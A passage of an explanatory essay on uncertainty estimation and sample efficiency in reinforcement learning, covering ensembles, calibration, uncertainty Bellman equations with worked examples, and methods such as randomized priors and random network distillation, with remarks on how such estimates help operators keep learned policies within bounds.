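# Uncertainty Estimation and Sample Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning, and What They Mean for Control

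## What do uncertainty, sample efficiency and control mean for a learned policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. It differs from supervised learning, where the training examples include the right answers. Researchers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that picks the agent's next action based on what the agent has observed so far. The policy is usually a neural network.

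Anyone relying on a learned policy will want to know how much experience the agent needed to learn it (sample efficiency) and whether the system measures what the agent has not yet learned (uncertainty). Both affect control, which is a designer's or operator's ability to keep the policy's behaviour within stated bounds and to correct or stop it.

### Prediction without action

Most methods for measuring uncertainty come from supervised learning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes the standard set-up. The training set contains N pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the name of the animal in it. Each pair is drawn independently from the same fixed distribution. A training procedure picks the function with the smallest average error on those pairs. New inputs come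 from the same distribution, so the error on held-out examples is a fair guide to the error in use.

When an image classifier labels a fox as a dog, it gets one photograph wrong, but the mistake doesn't change which photograph it is given next.

A prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more data could remove it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in what is being predicted, and no amount of data removes it. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a coin of unknown bias. After a handful of tosses, you are unsure about both the bias and the next toss. After a thousand, you know the bias well, but the next toss is just as random as before.

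Suppose that before the first toss, every bias of the coin from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of heads is one half, and the variance of the next toss (counting heads as 1 and tails as 0) is 0.25. About 0.083 of that variance comes from not knowing the bias, and 0.167 comes from the toss itself. If the coin then lands heads in exactly 500 of a thousand tosses, the probability of heads is still one half and the variance is still 0.25, but the part that comes from not knowing the bias has fallen to about 0.00025.

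So the forecast "50% heads" is the same before and after, and you cannot tell from a single probability which of the two situations you are in. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference may not matter if you have to answer at once, because a gambler forced to bet on the next toss should bet the same way in both cases. It matters when you can decline to answer, wait, or collect more data, and an operator of a learned policy would like to have those options.

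The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty holds only within a chosen model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict the toss better than chance, so uncertainty that had counted as aleatoric would become epistemic. Similarly, skidding is noise to a robot that can't detect ice, but with a better sensor the robot could learn to predict some of it.

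### Ensembles and calibration

A standard neural network returns an answer with no separate figure for its ignorance. One common remedy is an ensemble: several networks, trained separately, whose disagreement serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. If K networks return the predictions μ₁ to μ_K for the same input, with mean μ, then the measure that Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, use is the variance

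$$u_{\text{epistemic}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\mu_k-\mu)^2 .$$

The networks differ because each starts from its own random weights, and often because each sees its own random selection of the data. Training pulls them towards similar answers where examples are plentiful, but nothing makes them agree where examples are few. For example, suppose five networks estimate the probability that a picture shows a dog. If they return 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.08, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. If all five return 0.5, the mean is the same but the variance is zero, which suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous.

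Some theory supports that reading. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025), a thesis, starts from the bias-variance decomposition, a standard identity for expected squared error, and assigns its variance term to epistemic uncertainty and its noise term to aleatoric uncertainty. This assumes that epistemic uncertainty vanishes as data accumulate. For ensembles of deep networks in reinforcement learning, Charpentier and colleagues found no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that the disagreement shrinks in this way, and no guarantee that a finite ensemble gives meaningful estimates on extreme inputs. Networks that make the same mistake also agree with one another, so their variance is low where it should be high. The computation needed to train and use an ensemble also grows in proportion to the number of networks, as Manchingal,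 Bradley and colleagues (2025) note in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*.

Stated probabilities deserve trust if they are well calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. According to Manchingal and colleagues, neural networks are typically poorly calibrated, although corrections applied after training help. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that an image classifier mislabeled, one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% probability and the other as "stone wall" with 88%.

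Even good calibration is a limited guarantee, because it holds only on average over many cases. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a patient cares about the reliability of her own test result, not the test's reliability in general. The average is also specific to the distribution the cases came from. Supervised learning assumes that this distribution stays fixed, but an agent's actions change it, so calibration measured on earlier cases may not hold for later ones.

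### From predictions to policies

The usual mathematical model of acting with consequences is the Markov decision process. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. For a delivery robot, the state might include its position and battery charge, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be positive for a delivered parcel and negative for a collision. In most problems of interest, the agent does not initially know the transition function and has to learn from samples of it.

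One complete attempt at the task is an episode, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon, H. The return is the sum of the rewards collected over the episode, often with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, gives a feel for the size of the effect: with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts as 0.86, and after 17 steps as 0.84. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Values obey a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

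$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

Here V^π(s) is the value of state s under the policy π; π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s; R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for doing so; γ is the discount factor; and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The two sums run over all actions and all next states. In words, a state is worth the reward expected from the next action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. (With a fixed number of decisions per episode, the value also depends on how many are left.)

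An agent that doesn't know P cannot compute the right-hand side, but it can observe a single step from s to s′ with reward r and move its estimate for s towards r + γV(s′). Updating towards a target that contains another estimate is called bootstrapping.

Murphy works through an example with three states in a line, where the only reward is a 1 for stepping off the far end and γ is 0.9. All estimates start at zero. The first successful episode raises the estimate for moving forward from the last state to 1, the second raises the middle state's estimate to 0.9, and the third raises the first state's to 0.81. Information about the reward moves back one state per episode. An error in the last state's estimate would spread the same way, so value uncertainty, which is epistemic uncertainty about a policy's expected return, includes uncertainty about later steps as well as the next one.

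A language model trained by reinforcement learning fits the same scheme. Grünefeld and colleagues describe such a model as a function that takes the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). This function is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token. They note that for models trained to produce a long chain of intermediate text before answering, the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on whether the steps before it are valid, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. If the model can also search the web or run code, its tool calls are actions too, and one can measure the horizon in tool calls instead of tokens. Appending a token to the text involves no chance, so any randomness in the environment comes from the responses of tools or users, which are often unpredictable.

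### What learning costs

Experience can be hard to collect because robots wear out, simulators take computing time, and some things can only be learned by crashing. A method is more sample-efficient if it needs less experience to reach a given performance. Sample complexity measures this formally as the number of samples or episodes needed to reach a stated performance with a stated probability, for instance a policy within 5% of the best achievable value with probability 0.99.

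The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) states that the error in a coin's estimated bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n tosses, so halving the error takes four times as many tosses. The number of samples an agent needs also depends on the horizon and on how the agent explores. Murphy warns that methods that learn values or policies without first learning a model of the environment can need a great many interactions to find a good policy.

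Unlike sample complexity, regret takes into account how badly the agent performs while it learns. It is the total shortfall, over the whole learning period, between the expected return of the best policy and that of the policies the agent followed. Suppose the best possible return is 10. Agent A scores 4 in each of its first 100 episodes and 10 in every later one, while agent B scores 9 in every episode. If the standard is a return of at least 9.5, A needs 100 episodes of learning to meet it and B never does. But B has lower regret until episode 600. After 100 episodes, A's regret is 600 and B's is only 100. A's then stays at 600, while B's grows by 1 per episode.

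Which of the two measures is right depends on where the learning happens. A's bad episodes don't matter in a simulator, but they are the main concern on a public road. Even regret may understate how bad they are, because it penalizes a collision only as much as the reward function does.

### Control, and a neighbouring word

"Control" has a second meaning in this literature, one that does not imply that a person is in charge. Murphy, like most of the field, calls the task of computing the best policy "the control problem". In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, the environment is the "plant" and the agent is the "controller".

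"Controllability" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In control theory, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can drive it from any state to any other. This is a property of the plant, the system being controlled, and doesn't depend on who or what chooses the inputs. In discussions of AI safety, the word usually means that people can keep a system within bounds, correct it and stop it. A system can be controllable in the first sense but not the second. For example, a car with working steering, engine and brakes can reach any position on an open field, but if a badly trained policy is driving and there is no override, nobody can keep the car within bounds, correct it or stop it. The first kind of controllability may even make the second harder to achieve, because a plant that can reach every state can also reach the ones its operator has ruled out.

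Control in the operator's sense is harder to achieve for a policy than for a predictor, for two reasons. First, a policy's actions affect which data it collects. A robot that avoids the east corridor after one bad experience gathers no more data about it, and can remain ignorant of it however much it trains elsewhere. Second, one error can lead to others. Murphy points out that a policy trained to copy an expert may have low error on the states the expert visited but large error on the states it reaches by itself, since each action helps determine what the policy faces next. If a car drifts slightly towards the kerb, it reaches a position that the expert's data never covered, where its next action is likely to be worse.

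Operators can plan for a policy's epistemic uncertainty if they can measure it. They can have the robot slow down, stop or call a person when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold, and they can focus testing where disagreement is high. Manchingal and colleagues expect this kind of benefit from measuring epistemic uncertainty in sequential decision-making systems, where unmodeled uncertainty can lead to compounding errors and unsafe actions.

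An uncertainty threshold doesn't help when the system fails to detect its own ignorance. If the networks agree in a corridor that none of them has data on, the uncertainty reading stays below the threshold and the robot drives on at full speed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite the first death of a driver in a self-driving car, which happened after 130 million miles of testing and which other researchers attributed to extremely rare circumstances. The long test record had not exposed the gap, and a safeguard that waits for a warning from the system could have helped only if the system had detected that its situation was unfamiliar.

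## Why is uncertainty about long-run value harder to compute than uncertainty about a prediction?

An ensemble that predicts where a robot's next motor command will take it can measure one-step uncertainty, which covers only the next state and the immediate reward. An operator deciding whether to let the robot set off needs to know its value uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the expected return of the whole trip. Value uncertainty is harder to compute for three reasons. First, the agent never observes a value, so it has no labels to learn from. Second, uncertainty about later states makes the value of earlier states uncertain too, by an amount that depends on the policy. Third, the policy determines which data the agent collects.

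### Values are not labels

Photographs in a training set come with labels, but an agent's records contain only states, actions and rewards, not values. A value is the average return over all the episodes that could follow from a state. The closest thing the agent can observe is the return from a single episode, which is a noisy sample of the value, just as one toss is a noisy sample of a coin's bias.

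Noisy returns can easily be mistaken for uncertainty about value, even when the value is known exactly. Suppose a delivery robot will earn 100 if it gets across a road in time and nothing if it doesn't. If the robot knows that its chance of success is exactly 0.5, the value of its position is 50 and its value uncertainty is zero, but its returns still jump between 0 and 100, with a variance of 2,500. Suppose instead that the robot thinks the chance is either 0.4 or 0.5, with equal probability. The value is then either 40 or 50, so its variance is 25. The variance of the next return is 2,475, of which only 25 comes from the robot's uncertainty about its chance of success.

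Distributional reinforcement learning methods learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only its mean. Designers can use that distribution to build policies that avoid rare disasters. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) points out that the spread of this distribution is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the environment and in the policy's own choices. More data will make the robot's estimate of the spread more accurate but won't remove the spread, so a wide distribution of returns is not evidence that the robot has anything left to learn.

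An agent could still fit a value function to observed returns, treating them as noisy labels, but most practical methods bootstrap instead. Fitting to returns would give the agent only one label from each full episode, and each return measures the policy that produced it, so the labels go out of date as the policy improves.

Bootstrapping makes uncertainty about values harder to measure. Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, a probability for each possible answer, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. Several methods apply Bayesian regression to bootstrapped targets and treat the result as a posterior over values. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, showed that it is instead a posterior over what the Bellman operator returns. This operator takes a set of value estimates and returns the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the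 next state. A bootstrapped target is a noisy sample of what the operator returns for the current estimates, so if those estimates are wrong, it isn't a sample of the value.

For example, suppose that a hallway always leads to the road crossing, with no reward on the way and no discounting. The crossing is worth 50, but the robot's current estimate for it is 10. Every trip down the hallway then produces a target of exactly 10. After a thousand trips, a Bayesian regression that holds the estimate for the crossing fixed will assign the hallway a value of 10 with almost no uncertainty, although the hallway is also worth 50. The regression has correctly learned the result of applying the Bellman operator to the current estimate, but its uncertainty doesn't include the error in that estimate.

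Fellows and colleagues responded by making the posterior depend explicitly on the current value estimate. They then looked for an estimate that matches the posterior's average prediction of what the Bellman operator would return for it. They proved that, with unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on the true operator, or on the closest one the model can represent. But the proof doesn't establish that the posterior's width equals the uncertainty about values when data are scarce, which is when someone running the system most needs to know that uncertainty.

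Jorge, Eriksson and colleagues found related faults in earlier methods in *Inferential Induction* (2020). One method needed independent samples of the return, which bootstrapping can't supply. Another implicitly assumed that the environment behaves exactly like the transitions seen so far. They concluded that a coherent method has to reason about the values and the decision process together.

### What is unknown later counts earlier

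An agent reasoning about the decision process starts with a prior that gives a probability to each transition function P the environment might have. As data arrive, the agent uses Bayes' rule to turn the prior into a posterior over decision processes. For a small problem, the update can amount to counting how often each action led to each next state.

For each possible P, the policy has a definite value, which the ordinary Bellman equation computes. A posterior over P therefore implies a distribution over values, and value uncertainty is the spread of that distribution. Jorge and colleagues describe the direct way to estimate this spread, which is to repeatedly draw a decision process from the posterior and compute the policy's value in it. Luis Goncalves (2025) explains in *Uncertainty Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that each of these values already averages over the chance events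 within its process. The values therefore differ only because the processes differ, and this variation is epistemic.

The number of operations this method needs is proportional to the product of the number of sampled processes, the square of the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. With 100 samples, 1,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, assessing a single policy takes roughly 100 billion operations, and a robot with a camera has far more than 1,000 states.

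The Bellman equation builds long-run values out of one-step quantities, so researchers looked for an equation that does the same for variance. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2018), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, proposed the first one. They proved that the variance of a value is at most a local term plus the average variance at the next step. Their local term is

$$\nu(s,a)=\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat\mu(s,a)\big]+Q_{\max}^2\sum_{s'}\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]}$$

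Here μ̂(s, a) is the mean reward and P̂(s′ | s, a) is the transition probability. Both are uncertain, and the means and variances are taken over the posterior. Q_max is the largest possible value of any state and action, which is the horizon times the largest possible reward. Adding up the local terms along the policy's path gives an upper bound on the variance. The bound is loose because using Q_max amounts to assuming that the largest possible return depends on every uncertain transition.

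Zhou, Li and Wang (2020) tightened the bound by replacing Q_max with the values that the agent actually expects. In the notation of Luis and colleagues, slightly simplified, their equation is

$$W(s)=\gamma^2\Big(w(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar P}\big[W(s')\big]\Big)$$

$$w(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{P}\Big[\sum_{a,s'}\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar V(s')\Big]$$

P̄ is the average transition function under the posterior, and V̄(s′) is the average value of the next state. The 𝔼 in the first equation averages over the policy's next action and the next state drawn from P̄. The local term w(s) measures how much the expected value of the next state changes from one plausible P to another. If all the possible next states have the same average value, w(s) is zero, because which one comes next doesn't affect the expected value. The discount factor appears as γ² because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies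 its variance by γ².

W is still only an upper bound. Luis and colleagues found a local term that makes the equation exact under two assumptions. Their version is

$$U(s)=\gamma^2\Big(u(s)+\mathbb{E}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar P}\big[U(s')\big]\Big)$$

$$u(s)=\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,\bar P}\big[\bar V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a,s'\sim\pi,P}\big[V^{P}(s')\big]\Big]$$

U(s) is the variance of the value at s over the posterior, and V^P(s′) is the value of the next state if P is the true transition function. The expression before the minus sign measures how much the next state's average value varies when that state is drawn from the average transition function, which includes variation from both ignorance and chance. The expression after the minus sign is the variation that chance alone would produce within one decision process, averaged over all plausible decision processes.

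### A worked example

Luis and colleagues tried both equations on a process small enough to solve by hand. The agent starts at s₀ and makes no choices. It moves to s₂ with probability δ, which is either 0.6 or 0.7, and what happens at s₂ depends on another probability, β, which is either 0.4 or 0.5. All four combinations are equally likely. The numbers they report fit a version without discounting in which s₂ is worth 100β and the alternative to s₂ is worth nothing. Here s₂ can stand for the road crossing, and δ for the robot's chance of reaching it.

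| Chance of reaching the crossing (δ) | Value at the crossing (100β) | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 50 | 35 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 28 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 |

The four values at the start have a mean of 29.25 and a variance of 15.7, so a correct method should return 15.7.

At the crossing, the bound and the exact equation both give 25. At the start, the local term w is 5.0 and the average chance of reaching the crossing is 0.65, so the bound is 5.0 + 0.65 × 25 = 21.3. This is about 36% too high. In the exact equation the local term is −0.6, which gives the correct value, −0.6 + 0.65 × 25 = 15.7. The older bound of O'Donoghue and colleagues would be far looser, at about 176 even with Q_max set to 100, the largest return possible here.

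The local term u(s) can be negative because it is a correction to the sum, not a variance. The equation adds 0.65 × 25 = 16.25 for the robot's uncertainty about the crossing's value. The crossing contributes δ times its value to the value at the start, and multiplying a quantity by δ multiplies its variance by δ². The average of δ² is 0.425, so the right contribution is 0.425 × 25 = 10.625, which is 5.625 less than the equation adds. Uncertainty about δ itself adds 5.0625 to the variance. The local term has to include that amount and subtract the excess, so it is 5.0625 − 5.625 = −0.5625.

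The excess exists because the robot reaches the crossing only some of the time. If every transition were certain to happen or certain not to, δ would be 0 or 1, so δ² would equal δ and there would be no excess. Luis and colleagues prove the general result that the bound of Zhou and colleagues is exact when the environment and the policy are both deterministic.

The example also shows why one-step uncertainty is a poor substitute for uncertainty about long-run value. Suppose the robot learns that δ is exactly 0.65. An ensemble's predictions of the next state from the start then have no epistemic uncertainty. But the robot still doesn't know what the crossing, one step later, is worth, and this accounts for most of the original uncertainty about the value at the start. That value is either 26 or 32.5, with a variance of about 10.6.

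How much uncertainty about the road contributes to value uncertainty depends on the policy. If the robot could stay at the depot for a guaranteed return of zero, the policy of staying there would have no value uncertainty, even though the robot would know no more about the road. So an operator can't attach a single value uncertainty to a place or a dataset, and has to recompute it each time training changes the policy.

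### What the exact equation assumes

The proof requires the uncertainty about reaching a state to be uncorrelated with the uncertainty about that state's value. Luis and colleagues make two assumptions to ensure this. The first is that the agent's uncertainty about the transitions from one state is independent of its uncertainty about the transitions from any other. The second is that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. If it could return to a state, the transition probabilities there would affect both the next step and the value of the states that follow.

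Most real tasks involve revisiting states. A standard workaround, called unrolling, replaces each state with a separate copy for each time step, so that "in the corridor at step 3" and "in the corridor at step 4" count as different states. Luis and colleagues describe the no-revisiting assumption as non-restrictive for this reason. In his later thesis, Luis Goncalves is more cautious. He says that the results do not hold in general for decision processes with cycles, and that cutting the unrolled process off after a fixed number of steps makes it only an approximation. Unrolling also makes the independence assumption harder to justify. The corridor is equally slippery at steps 3 and 4, so the copies share the same unknown probabilities. Treating them as independent ignores what the agent could learn about one copy from the other.

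Treating states as independent is reasonable when the agent keeps a separate table entry for each one. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on one corridor also changes its predictions for similar corridors. This generalization is the reason to use a network, since no robot can see every possible camera image. But it also means that the network's errors are correlated. If it underestimates how far the robot skids on one patch of ice, it will probably do so on the next patch too.

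Correlated errors can make the true variance larger than the equations imply. Suppose that in the worked example δ and β both depend on how icy the ground is, so both are high or both are low. The value at the start is then either 35 or 24, with a variance of about 30. Zhou and colleagues' bound is still 21.3, because it depends only on the separate uncertainties about δ and β, so it is no longer an upper bound. For an operator this is a worse failure than the 36% overestimate, because it makes the robot's value estimate look more certain than it is.

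Luis and colleagues use neural networks for continuous states and actions, but they acknowledge that no one has formally proved that an uncertainty Bellman equation exists in that setting. When the assumptions fail, the exact equation can return a negative variance. They prevent this by replacing negative local terms with zero. Under the original assumptions, the result lies between the exact variance and the bound of Zhou and colleagues.

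A longer follow-up paper, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023), reports a further difficulty. The researchers estimated w with ensembles of neural networks and found that it averaged only about 0.001 across many environments, even though the networks could disagree widely about values. This can happen because w depends on the average of the networks' value estimates. If one network's estimate rises from one state to the next while another's falls, the average can stay flat, which leaves w close to zero. Such small numbers made it hard to train another network to add them up, so the researchers replaced w with the disagreement between the value networks, which takes less computation. In theory this substitute gives only an upper bound, so the method they used for large problems is no longer exact, although exactness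 was the reason for the new equation. Whether disagreement between networks measures ignorance well is a separate question.

### The policy decides which data arrive

A person who trains a classifier can collect the data first and measure uncertainty afterwards. For an agent that learns by acting, the uncertainty estimate often helps to decide what data it collects. Luis and colleagues choose the policy that maximizes

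$$\bar V+\lambda\sqrt{U}$$

where λ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. A positive λ gives optimism: the agent is drawn to actions whose value is uncertain, and learns about them by trying them. A negative λ gives pessimism, and the agent avoids them. Either way, an error in U changes where the agent goes, which changes the data behind the next estimate of U.

Overstated variance leads an optimistic agent to the wrong places. Suppose the robot can choose between a route to the crossing and a route where nothing happens by chance, and both have the same average value and a value variance of 15.7. The bound of Zhou and colleagues is 15.7 for the route without chance events and 21.3 for the route to the crossing. An optimistic robot that relied on the bound would favour the crossing, although it is equally uncertain about the value of both routes. This kind of error more easily makes the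 agent favour noisy routes when the environment is noisier.

A different mistake exaggerates the uncertainty of long routes. Many exploration methods add a bonus to the reward at each step, in proportion to the standard deviation of what the agent doesn't know about that step. O'Donoghue and colleagues give an example with two actions. One leads to a single random reward with variance σ². The other leads to a chain of H states, each with an independent random reward of variance σ²/H. After the agent has tried each action n times, the uncertainty about both values is the same: a variance of σ²/n, or a standard deviation of σ/√n. But the bonuses along the chain add up to

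$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{Hn}}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{H}{n}}$$

which is √H times too large. Independent variances add up along a path, but standard deviations do not. With a chain of ten states, the agent has to try the long action ten times as often as the short one before their bonuses are equal.

O'Donoghue and colleagues simulated this case with ten states and made the short action better. The agent with per-step bonuses took much longer to discover this than an agent that used the uncertainty Bellman equation, and it had much higher regret, even though the researchers had tuned the size of its bonus. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the first agent added a fixed bonus to each action's estimated value, while the second added random noise scaled to its uncertainty. But the arithmetic predicts the result regardless of that difference.

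Some agents learn from a fixed set of records and can't collect new data. As their policy improves, it starts to favour states and actions that are rare in the records. The value estimates for these states and actions rest on little evidence, and the agent can't correct them by trying the actions.

An agent would need more than a perfect value of U to explore as well as possible. U describes the agent's current beliefs about a fixed policy, but a good explorer would also consider how each action will change its beliefs and what it could do with the new knowledge. For example, a detour down an unknown corridor may be worthwhile on the first of a hundred deliveries but not on the last, when no deliveries remain in which to use what the agent learns.

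A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process is an exact way to plan like this. It treats the agent's beliefs as part of the state, so an action changes both the robot's position and what it believes. The best policy in this enlarged process explores exactly as much as is worthwhile given the prior. Fellows and colleagues call such policies the gold standard.

The enlarged process grows exponentially with the horizon, as Jorge and colleagues note. If there are two actions at each step and each can have two outcomes, there are four possible continuations per step, about a million possible histories after ten steps and about a trillion after twenty. Each history can leave the agent with different beliefs. According to O'Donoghue and colleagues, exact planning can be infeasible even for very small problems, and direct approximations to it can fail badly. Practical agents instead estimate the uncertainty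 of a policy's value under their current beliefs, adjust the value estimate up or down by some multiple of that uncertainty, and estimate it again when new data come in.

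## How do deep learning agents estimate their own ignorance, and how well?

An agent that keeps a table for a small problem can compute its value uncertainty from a posterior over decision processes. This isn't possible for an agent that learns from camera images with a neural network, so its designers substitute a number that takes little computation and tends to be large where data are scarce. Most of these substitutes rely on the fact that, away from the data, a network's output still depends on its random initial weights.

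### Ensembles of value networks

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. A deep Q-network (DQN) learns Q by bootstrapping, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues introduced in 2016, trains several such networks. (The name refers to the statistical bootstrap, which reuses random subsets of a dataset, not to bootstrapped targets.) *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a random mask hides part of the agent's experience from each network. To act, the agent picks one network at random and follows its estimates. The spread of the networks' estimates serves as the measure of value uncertainty.

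Whether the spread among networks reflects uncertainty depends on the targets they are trained towards. Suppose three networks value the road crossing at 10, 50 and 90, and a hallway leads to the crossing with no reward on the way and no discounting. If each network bootstraps from its own estimate, the three come to value the hallway at 10, 50 and 90 too, which correctly carries the uncertainty about the crossing back to the hallway. Many algorithms instead train all the networks towards one shared, pessimistic target, such as the mean minus one standard deviation, which here is 50 − 32.7 = 17.3. All three networks then value the hallway at 17.3. This estimate is cautious, but the spread is zero, which wrongly suggests that the hallway's value is certain.

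Even the caution is unreliable, as Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, showed by working out what both schemes converge to when the networks are infinitely wide. Each scheme subtracts a penalty from the ordinary value estimate. With separate targets, the errors travel back along the path first and the algorithm takes their standard deviation afterwards, so the penalty can't be negative. With shared targets, the algorithm takes the standard deviations first and then carries them back, using the weights with which the network generalizes from one state to another. Some of those weights can be negative. (If you draw a line through two points and extend it past the second, raising the first point lowers the far end.)

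For example, suppose the standard deviations at two states are 1 and 3, and the second state enters the first state's estimate with weight −0.5. The shared-target penalty is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the estimate that was meant to be pessimistic is higher than the ordinary one. With separate targets and independent errors, the penalty is about 1.8.

Ghasemipour and colleagues looked for this reversal in 1,000 small random problems with linear models. They discarded the problems in which learning was liable to diverge and found the reversal in 221 of the rest. They built the problems to expose the flaw, so the count doesn't indicate how often it occurs in practice. But they report that separate targets outperformed highly tuned competing methods by a wide margin on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot had to learn from recorded data. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via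 Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) attributes the failure of shared targets in those mazes to too much pessimism, which suggests that shared targets can produce either too much pessimism or too little.

Ensembles of separate networks need a lot of computation. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues reduced it by giving one network ten output heads that share the lower layers. An iteration on a graphics processor took 20.7 seconds with ten heads and 18.5 seconds with one. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried several ensembles that need less computation and work well in supervised learning, but none matched fully separate networks on the harder tasks.

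### When the networks agree without data

An ensemble is only useful for estimating ignorance if its members disagree where data are missing. In a simple regression task in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the spread of the members' predictions rose smoothly with distance from the training points. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues ran a similar test with ten networks in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026), but the spread collapsed between clusters of training points, where there were no data.

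A common remedy is the randomized prior. Each ensemble member outputs the sum of a trainable network f and a fixed, random network g. Training adjusts f so that the sum fits the labels. If the label is 5 and g outputs 2 in one member and −1 in another, their f networks learn to output 3 and 6. At an input far from the data, g might output 4 and −3. If the f networks still output 3 and 6 there, the sums are 7 and 3, so the members disagree.

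How much disagreement remains depends on the choice of g. Researchers have mostly used small, ordinary random networks. Diaz-Bone and colleagues found that such a network was nearly a straight line across their test range, so a member that had learned to cancel it at the clusters also cancelled it between them. When they replaced it with a sum of random cosine waves, the uncertainty grew with distance from the data. The designer has to set the typical wavelength, which means deciding in advance how far from the data an input must be for the uncertainty to be large. The method also needs a meaningful measure of distance between inputs, which is easier to find for joint angles than for camera images.

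Value learning adds a complication. When f + g bootstraps from its own estimate, the arithmetic is the same as training f alone on the altered reward

$$\tilde r = r+\gamma\,g(s',a')-g(s,a)$$

If the true reward is 0, γ is 0.9, and the prior is 3 at the current step and −2 at the next, f trains on a reward of −4.8. With complete data f could still learn the right answer, but with limited data these swings in the prior add noise to the value estimate. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore use three networks. One learns the value from the real rewards, another learns to cancel the prior on visited states, and the third carries what remains of the prior back from later states to earlier ones. They tested this method on a fixed policy for swinging up a pole on a cart. The three networks separated familiar from unfamiliar states better than ordinary training did, and their uncertainty tracked the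 value error more closely. Both results held across a range of wavelengths.

### Estimators that look one step ahead

An ensemble of networks that predict the next state and the reward gives only one-step uncertainty. Converting this into value uncertainty requires a method such as the uncertainty Bellman equation, which relies on its own assumptions.

Random network distillation (RND), a 2019 method by Burda and colleagues, needs just two networks. The target network g has random weights that never change. The predictor u trains to reproduce g's output on the states and actions in the data. For any new input x, the uncertainty is the remaining error:

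$$\tfrac12\big(u(x)-g(x)\big)^2$$

The target g is deliberately arbitrary and unrelated to the task, so u can match it only where u has trained. Because g is a fixed function of the input, random rewards add no noise to it.

But a low error means only that the agent has seen something similar before, not that it knows what happens later. The usual fix is to treat the error as a reward and train another value network to add it up along the policy's path. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) points out that training gives this reward only to transitions in the data, so an untried action never receives any, although its bonus should be the largest. Designers can correct this by adding the local error directly to the value network's output.

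### Universal value-function uncertainties

Zanger and colleagues' own method keeps the fixed random network but changes what the learner trains on. They generate a synthetic reward from g:

$$r_g = g(s,a)-\gamma\,g(s',a')$$

Here a′ is the action that the policy under evaluation would take in the next state. The learner u trains by bootstrapping on this reward, as if it were learning an ordinary value function. The correct value function is known in advance to be g, because adding γg(s′, a′) to r_g gives g(s, a). The uncertainty is the squared difference between u and g. The disturbance that randomized priors introduce is r_g with the sign reversed. Zanger and colleagues use a separate network for it, so it can't disturb the estimate of the real value.

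They explain the method with a chain of states in which the recorded agent always took action a, moving one state along each time until the chain ended. The records therefore cover the whole path of a policy that also always takes a. No value follows the last step, so the synthetic reward there equals g and u learns it exactly. The error then disappears from the earlier states one at a time.

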